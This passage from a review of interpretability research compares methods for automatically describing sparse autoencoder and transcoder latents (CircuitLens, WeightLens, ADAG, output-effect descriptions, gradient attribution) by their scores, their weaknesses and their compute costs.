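The researchers first record where each latent fires in 24 million tokens of text. They then divide its activations into 20 bands and sample 100 activations, giving rare, strong ones a better chance. For each example, they use the head and source-token scores described above to calculate how much every earlier token contributed through each attention head. They keep the activating token and any source tokens with unusually large contributions, and mask the rest of the text.

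The researchers can also trace the latent's effect on the output. They have the model continue the text for up to 15 tokens and keep the generated tokens that the latent contributed to.

Next, they group the examples by cause. Each example has a set of contributing latents and heads, with each head labeled by how far back it reached. The similarity between two examples is the number of contributors they share divided by the number of distinct contributors in the two sets combined. If they share three out of five, the similarity is 0.6. A clustering algorithm then groups similar examples. The explainer describes each group from the masked snippets and combines these descriptions into one.

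Masking revealed a pattern in latent 619 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The latent fires on words for many different things. The words within a group sometimes shared a theme, but nothing obvious connected the groups. The tokens left after masking showed that the text had either named the thing explicitly or pointed to it with a word such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter". The latent seems to respond to how the text refers to something, which was hard to tell from the highlighted words alone.

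For latent 91 in layer 21, the output was more informative. This latent fires on "on" and on some verbs, which suggests a label about prepositions or perhaps scientific prose. Tracing showed that it mainly helps the model write "the basis of" and "based on". For example, the model continued "Subsequent work in this direction shall be conducted on" with "the basis of the results". Golimblevskaia and colleagues don't say whether the latent's logit weights would have suggested the same phrases with much less computation.

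For some latents, circuit information improved the descriptions very little. One latent fires on colour words, and its example-based descriptions were "description of colors associated with clothing and objects" and "words describing colors or materials". CircuitLens gave a longer description that mentioned colour adjectives, often for clothing, and materials. With one clustering setting, it split the examples into white clothes and green or black containers. White flowers and a grey mouse belonged to neither group. The clusters don't necessarily correspond to separate meanings, because examples can differ in the smaller causes of the latent's activation even when one description fits them all.

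### What the scores show about CircuitLens

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared CircuitLens with the same two baselines in ten layers of Gemma 2 2B. MaxAct\* used a collection of 2.3 billion tokens, about a hundred times the size of the one used for CircuitLens, so they also ran CircuitLens on the larger collection. The table gives averages over the ten layers for the version of CircuitLens that traces both inputs and outputs.

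| Description | Texts | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | – | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct\* | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| CircuitLens | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| CircuitLens | 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| CircuitLens and WeightLens | 24 million tokens | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.03 |

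The study's best evidence that circuit information improves descriptions comes from comparing CircuitLens with MaxAct\* on the same texts. CircuitLens was much better on clarity and somewhat better on responsiveness. Purity hardly changed on average and was slightly lower in the last three layers tested.

However, the size of the gain in each layer suggests that something besides circuit information contributed. Clarity rose most in layer 0, from 0.49 to 0.82, even though that layer has almost no circuit for the method to find and its latents averaged only 1.05 groups each. In layer 12, where most latents depend heavily on context, clarity rose only from 0.17 to 0.27.

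One possible reason is that masking directs the explainer to a single token or short phrase, which is often all that matters for a latent in layer 0. For CircuitLens, the explainer also had different instructions, which required it to look for repeated words, punctuation and word endings before it considered meaning. Such instructions might help with ordinary examples too, and the study has no control that changes only the instructions or masks tokens without tracing them. Circuit information may therefore account for only part of the improvement.

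With the smaller collection, CircuitLens matched MaxAct\* on clarity but scored well below it on responsiveness and purity. Adding the tokens from WeightLens made up some of the difference. Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that circuit-based descriptions still depend on the data set, but the sampling also differed between the two collections. Examples came from the whole activation range in the smaller one and only from the top of the range in the larger one, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from having fewer texts.

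No method did well on faithfulness. The highest average in any layer was 0.15, for a version of WeightLens that included promoted tokens. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this mainly to the latents themselves. An SAE on the residual stream decomposes everything the stream carries at that point. A transcoder latent contributes only to one layer's MLP output, and other parts of the model may do much the same job, so steering a single latent rarely changes the text much. They suggest steering groups of latents or whole circuits instead. Until someone does that, we can't tell from the scores which method best describes what a latent does to the output.

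All these results are for transcoder latents. WeightLens depends on their fixed links, so it can't handle SAE latents directly. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think CircuitLens could work for SAEs with gradient-based attribution but have not tested this.

### ADAG: describing groups of neurons

Arora and colleagues designed ADAG to find a circuit, group its units and describe each group without human help. Their experiments used MLP neurons as the units, although the method would also accept latents.

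The pipeline starts from a set of prompts and traces the model's five highest logits back to the neurons that contributed most. It then gives each neuron an attribution profile, which has two parts for every prompt. The first lists how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation. The second lists how much the neuron contributed to each of the chosen logits. For a neuron with activation $m$ and a logit $\ell_j$, this contribution is

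$$m\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial m}$$

Together the two parts describe what activates the neuron and what it promotes, including effects of tokens far from where it fires.

To group the neurons, ADAG compares their profiles. Let $a$ be the cosine similarity between two neurons' input attributions on a prompt, and $c$ the similarity between their output contributions, with negative values set to zero. Their overall similarity is the harmonic mean,

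$$\frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

averaged over the prompts on which both neurons appear. If $a = 0.8$ and $c = 0.2$, the result is 0.32, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. If one neuron promotes the answers that the other suppresses, the result is zero. This keeps neurons with the same trigger but opposite effects apart. In a test with 64 groups, practically no pair within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with about 10 per cent of pairs when a standard algorithm clustered the combined profiles.

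ADAG averages the profiles within each group and gives the averages to two explainer models, one for inputs and one for outputs. Each explainer proposes several descriptions. A simulator model then uses each description, without the true profile, to predict the attribution of each token or the effect on each logit. ADAG scores each description by the correlation between the predicted and true values and keeps the one with the highest score.

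Arora and colleagues tested the descriptions on eight hand-made groups for the Dallas example in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An expert also wrote descriptions for these groups, using the same information as the explainer models. The table rounds the scores to two decimals.

| Group | Inputs: human | Inputs: model | Outputs: human | Outputs: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
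| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

On average, the models did about as well as the expert on inputs (0.774 against 0.779) and better on outputs (0.812 against 0.648). But the table compares the best of 20 descriptions from the models with one person's attempt. Raising the number of attempts from 5 to 20 substantially improved the input scores, so part of the models' advantage may come from selecting the best of many attempts using the same test that determines the final score.

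The experiment can't show whether circuit information improves descriptions, because the expert and the models all had it. A third set of descriptions, written from activating examples and scored by the same simulator, would have been a more useful comparison for that purpose.

Arora and colleagues also tested some automatic labels by intervention. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Switching off the group "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Switching off "capital city first token" made "Texas" the most likely answer. These changes fit the labels, but most groups had little effect when switched off individually.

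In a second task, the prompt sometimes led the model to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Without intervention, 28 per cent of its replies gave harmful advice. Switching off a group called "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88 per cent, and doubling a group that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90 per cent. Switching off the redirect group also made 21 per cent of replies incoherent, up from 5 per cent.

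Switching off a third group, labeled "urgent medication reminders", prevented all harmful replies. Based on where the group acts and what happens without it, Arora and colleagues think it mainly helps the model follow instructions in general. The automatic label misdescribed this role even though the explainer had been given both the group's causes and its effects.

### Descriptions from a latent's effects

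Logit weights and steering provide some of the information a circuit would, without circuit tracing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on activating examples with two kinds based on output effects. For the first, they gave an explainer model the 50 tokens that the latent's logit weights raise most and the 50 they lower most. For the second, called TokenChange, they amplified the latent on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each and recorded which logits changed most. TokenChange includes effects through later layers, which logit weights omit.

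The researchers tested the descriptions on latents and neurons in Gemma 2 2B, two versions of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. A description passed if the latent's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers steered the model with the latent and with two random ones. A judge model read the three sets of text and had to pick the one that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

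Descriptions based on examples generally did better on the input test, and those based on effects did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining all three kinds of evidence was usually best on both. For Gemma 2, the combinations improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 per cent. Output effects also helped the researchers find activating inputs for some latents that had been considered dead because nobody had found a text that activated them. Tracing can't easily start from such latents, because it needs a prompt that activates them.

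Passing the input test is easier than scoring well on FADE's clarity test, because the input test requires only a difference between two averages. The output test is also relative, so a vague description can pass if the other two sets of texts fit it even less. The results still show that an explainer needs information about a feature's effects to describe them well, and that a single matrix multiplication can supply a useful amount of it.

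### Latents that track inputs and latents that steer

Some latents may have no good description that covers both what activates them and how they affect the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored each latent on how well it captures patterns in the input and on whether it has an understandable effect on the output. Few latents scored highly on both. When the researchers removed those with low output scores, steering with the rest worked two to three times better and became competitive with methods that require labelled data. A latent that accurately detects a topic may therefore be a poor way to make the model write about it. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) likewise proposes using gradients from the model's output, as well as activations on the input, to choose latents for steering.

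Researchers often look for the latents behind a behaviour by checking which activations accompany it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why activations alone can't show which latents cause the behaviour. Suppose two activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal on natural texts, but the model's output depends only on $x_2$. A statistical model fitted to $x_1$ would predict that raising it by 1 raises the output by 1, but raising $x_1$ alone doesn't change the output. More natural texts wouldn't reveal this, because the data would look the same if the model used $x_1$ instead.

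The paper proves this more generally. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they don't vary across natural texts, the observed activations and outputs can't determine the size or even the sign of its effect without further assumptions about the model. The gradient supplies the missing information, as it does in attribution patching.

Guo and colleagues tested this on four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming the language spoken in a country. They removed latents one at a time and compared the effects with gradient estimates and with predictions from a linear probe fitted to each latent's score at the end of the prompt. Among removals that changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe scored below half partly because a prediction of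 no change counted as wrong. Many of the latents affected the answer from earlier positions and never fired at the end of the prompt, where the probe's scores were taken.

Guo and colleagues open with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma 2 9B gives the answer "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that a statistical method ranked first for this task barely changed that probability, while removing the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. They chose the example after seeing their aggregate results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

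The gradient was still a good guide to the effect of steering a latent by about its maximum activation, but at five times that amount it was badly wrong for most latents. This matters for interventions like those of Lindsey and colleagues, which often went far beyond normal activations. The method also estimates a latent's effect on only one chosen output, and it doesn't describe the latent or show what made it fire.

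### Whether a cheap output test is enough

Tests that take little compute seem to capture much of what current automated tracing adds about a latent's effects. On the larger text collection, a version of CircuitLens that traces only inputs scored 0.60 for clarity, 0.76 for responsiveness and 0.64 for purity. Tracing outputs as well raised clarity and responsiveness by about 0.01 or 0.02 and left purity and faithfulness practically unchanged. Clarity, responsiveness and purity mostly concern inputs, so they may miss gains such as the discovery that latent 91 promotes "based on". But a researcher could also look for that effect by amplifying the latent and reading the model's text.

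An output test can't show why a latent fires, so it would not have shown that latent 619 depends on words such as "this" and "former". Deleting or replacing earlier words might have, since that also tests causes and doesn't require a full circuit. None of these studies scored descriptions that combine examples, output effects and a few edited prompts against CircuitLens or ADAG on the same latents, so it is uncertain how often tracing adds something to such descriptions.

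The methods differ more clearly in cost.

| Method | Work required |
|---|---|
| Logit weights | One matrix multiplication per latent |
| TokenChange | 32 prompts of 32 tokens with the latent amplified |
| Gradient estimate | One backward pass per prompt, shared by all latents in the SAE |
| WeightLens | Dot products with embeddings and earlier latents, and a short run for each candidate token |
| CircuitLens, inputs only | 8 GPU-hours per 1,000 latents, after 5 GPU-hours to record activations |
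| CircuitLens with 15 output tokens | About 20 GPU-hours per 1,000 latents, after the same 5 GPU-hours |
| ADAG | About 6 hours on four GPUs to trace 10,000 arithmetic prompts |

The CircuitLens figures are for Gemma 2 2B on an A100 GPU. ADAG used Llama 3.1 8B and newer H100 GPUs, and its figure leaves out the descriptions.

At these rates, CircuitLens would need about 8,000 GPU-hours to trace the inputs of a million latents, or 20,000 to trace both inputs and outputs. At an assumed price of one dollar per GPU-hour, tracing the inputs alone would cost 40 times Paulo and colleagues' estimate of 200 dollars for a million ordinary descriptions. The two figures may not cover the same steps, but the difference is large enough to discourage tracing a whole dictionary. For a single latent, tracing inputs and outputs takes a little over a minute of GPU time once the activations are available.
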